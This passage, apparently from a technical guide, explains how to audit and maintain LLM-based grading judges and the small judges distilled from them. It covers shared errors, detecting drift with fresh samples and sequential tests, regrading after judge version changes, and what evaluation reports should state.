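Those were two independent judges from different companies. Disagreement is less informative when one judge taught the other, because the two agree on any error the distilled judge copied. How2Judge and GPT-5 disagreed on 19 of the 200 human-labeled instructions, and reviewers who read those 19 would find only 12 of How2Judge's 39 errors. If the second judge were as accurate as GPT-5 but made its errors independently, reviewers would find about 32 of the 39, but they would have to read about 60 items. Judges from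 different companies share some errors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Errors on which the judges agree

Suppose two judges agree on 9,000 of 10,000 pass-or-fail items and are both wrong on 900 of those. People who review only the 1,000 disagreements will find none of the 900 shared errors. If the distilled judge is also wrong on 600 of the disputed items, the review will find 600 of its 1,500 errors.

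To find the errors that both judges make, people also have to grade a random sample of the items on which the judges agree. A sample of 200 would contain about 20 shared errors, which puts the distilled judge's overall error rate at 15%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. Including the disputed items, this takes 1,200 human grades. Grading 1,000 agreed items and only 200 disputed ones would take the same number of grades and cut the margin to about 1.8 points. Reviewing every disagreement makes sense if the team wants to correct individual verdicts, but it is a poor way to measure accuracy.

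*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, provides an example of a broader audit. Its two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 responses that both graded, leaving only about 760 disagreements. Three people labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of the five ways of framing a request, rather than reviewing only the disagreements. Agreement was lowest on "covert" requests, both between the judges and between judges and people.

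Developers can also look for signs of error that don't depend on disagreement. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score for each verdict from a panel of judges without using human labels. The score rises when the panel's preference is close to even, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict, or when changes such as swapping the two answers affect the verdict. On multiple-choice questions, the majority vote was wrong on 23% of all items but only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On chatbot comparisons, the figures were 34% and 20%. A risk score can direct reviewers to suspicious items, but a 20% error rate in the lower-risk half is too high to leave those items unchecked.

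### When the material changes

A fixed test set can't reveal this kind of drift. If the distilled judge is frozen and deterministic, it will give the same verdicts on the same items next year. The large judge's stored verdicts won't change either, so measured fidelity will stay the same even if the distilled judge now misgrades much of the live traffic. Detecting the drift requires the current large judge to grade a fresh random sample of that traffic.

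There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. ZeroEntropy's *Distillation Drift*, a post by a company that trains small specialized models, describes distilled judges that disagree with their teachers on 3–8% of items at launch and 15–30% months later. But its worked examples use simulated data and it names no deployed system, so it suggests the problem without documenting a real case. No published study appears to have tracked a named distilled judge's agreement with its teacher on live traffic. The loss of accuracy on newer models' answers, described earlier, makes the problem plausible.

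The number of fresh items needed depends on the smallest fall the team wants to detect:

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the original agreement rate and p₁ is the lower one. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The team needs about 316 items to detect a fall from 90% to 85%, and about 1,850 to detect a fall from 90% to 88%.

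The formula treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure came from a test on 200 items, its uncertainty would limit the chance of detecting a five-point fall to about 65%, however many fresh items the team checked. If the team used samples of equal size at launch and later, it would need about 690 items each time.

At the prices Chang and colleagues paid, 316 grades from GPT-5 would cost less than a dollar, while human labels for the same items would cost about $5,700. A team can therefore afford to check fidelity every week but may be able to afford to check accuracy only a few times a year.

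Overall agreement can hide a problem in one source of traffic. If agreement falls from 90% to 60% on a new product that supplies 10% of traffic, the overall rate falls only to 87%. Developers should therefore sample new sources separately.

Checking every week also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm risk, repeated every week on new samples, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tried a common form of repeated testing that retests recent results after every new observation. It raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

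Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the claim is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. A team can therefore check the total after every item without raising the risk of a false alarm. In the same test, this method raised false alarms in 3% of runs.

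### Has the product changed, or the judge?

When scores fall, the product may have gotten worse or the judge may have become stricter. To tell these apart, Li keeps a set of "anchors", stored answers that people have already rated, and has the current large judge regrade them regularly. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings differs from what it was originally, the judge has changed.

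Li tested this with a cheap Gemini judge that graded every item and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded about 30% of them. Partway through, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. When it used 50 anchors and regraded them a quarter as often, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each.

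That replacement raised most scores slightly, so it couldn't be mistaken for a fall in quality. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores. On chatbot answers, the system correctly reported a judge change in 110 of 120 runs, half of which also included a real fall in quality. In those runs, the team would have to correct the judge before knowing whether the product had also gotten worse. The arrangement cost 64% as much as having Gemini 3.1 Pro grade everything. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real falls in quality.

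Neither of Li's judges learned from the other, but the same check works for a distilled pair. If the distilled judge is frozen, two comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Agreement between the judges on fresh items | Large judge's agreement with its own stored verdicts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The material has changed |
| Falls | Falls | The large judge has changed, and perhaps the material too |
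| Stays the same | Stays the same | No visible change, but both judges may be making the same new errors |

The large judge's verdicts vary a little between runs, so a drop in agreement with its old verdicts suggests that the judge has changed only if the drop is larger than that variation. Only fresh human labels can reveal new errors that both judges make.

### When the standard changes

Scores can also change because the team has changed its definition of a good answer. Le and colleagues found that revisions to LinkedIn's grading policy could shift its metrics even when the search system had not changed. Without version numbers on the policy, these shifts looked like regressions, and people lost trust in the scores. LinkedIn now versions the policy like software, so the team can trace a shift to a change in the rules.

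Editing the prompt can change the large judge's verdicts the same day, while the distilled judge may keep applying the rule it learned in training. Fidelity would then fall suddenly even though neither model had changed. Storing the rubric version and both judges' versions with every verdict makes the cause easy to find.

A new version of the large judge can have a similar effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale. If a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between grading two classes, the second class would score much lower even if it wrote equally well. The two versions' scores had almost the same correlation with human scores (0.53 and 0.51), because correlation doesn't measure how strict a judge is.

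### Regrading a common set

To compare old and new scores, developers have both versions of the judge grade the same stored answers. Suppose an old model passed 70% of 500 answers under the old judge, and a new model passes 66% under the new judge, so the new model seems four points worse. The developers then have the new judge regrade the old model's answers. It fails 40 that the old judge passed and passes 10 that the old judge failed, which lowers the old model's pass rate to 64%. Under the new judge, the new model is two points ahead, though a lead that small could be due to chance.

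Having both judges grade the same answers also makes the shift between them easier to measure. In this example, the standard error of the shift is 1.4 points. It would have been 3.0 if each judge had graded a different set of 500 answers.

Regrading a small set of items can be enough to detect a large shift in a judge's scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. On average, adjusting each version's scores with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline, though any single adjustment was typically off by about seven points.

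No adjustment can restore a changed ranking, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a test that uses about 200 judge calls on a small set of stored items and looks for three problems:

- **The new judge barely separates the items.** If more than half of them get the same score, the team should not use the judge.
- **The order has changed** by more than it does when one version grades the set twice. The team should regrade the old results or keep the old judge.
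- **Only the strictness has changed.** If more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, the team should adjust the scores.

The most serious problem was that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each. A team that read only the explanations would have missed this. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 mainly made scores stricter and moved 33% of proposals across the pass mark. Adjusting the scores cut that to 19%, so many individual verdicts still changed even in this simplest case. The researchers chose the test's cutoffs after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two further pairs of judges, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

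If a provider is withdrawing the large judge, as OpenAI is with o3 and GPT-5, the team has to do this while the old judge and its replacement are both available. A frozen distilled judge can grade both old and new material by the same method, which keeps scores comparable during the change. The team still needs fresh human labels to check that the distilled judge grades the new material well.

### What an evaluation report should state

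Several recent papers propose reporting standards for judges. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions, including which version of the model was used and when it was accessed, how the final score is calculated, and how the developers plan to maintain or retire the system. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends reporting the direction of the judge's bias, the full distribution of its scores and the reliability of the human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering any question about the judge itself requires either trusted labels or tests with differently worded instructions.

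Missing verdicts matter too. In *SciIntBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable verdict on 4.5% of responses, more than the 3.7% on which the judges disagreed. In an experiment where judges debated, Yang and colleagues counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A. Some pairs' accuracy rose by more than 24 points, but the researchers hadn't saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

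For a large judge and a judge distilled from it, a report should state:

| Subject | Facts to state |
|---|---|
| Versions | Each judge's exact version, settings and prompt, the rubric version, and the dates of grading |
| Training | Which large judge supplied the labels, how many, and on what material |
| Links to the systems under test | Whether either judge supplied training data or rewards for any of them |
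| Division of work | Which judge graded what, the share of each model's answers passed to the large judge, and any correction of the averages |
| Fidelity | Raw agreement, kappa and agreement on failures, with the number and date of the items and the large judge's agreement with itself |
| Accuracy | Both judges' results on the same human reference, with margins of error and the number of items both got wrong |
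| Human reference | How many people labeled each item, how well they agreed, and whether the team also used the set to choose or adjust a judge |
| Direction of errors | Wrong passes and wrong fails, counted separately for each model under test |
| Missing verdicts | How many there were and how the system counted them |
| Checks since launch | The latest results on fresh items, any regrading after a version change, and the plan for replacing the large judge |
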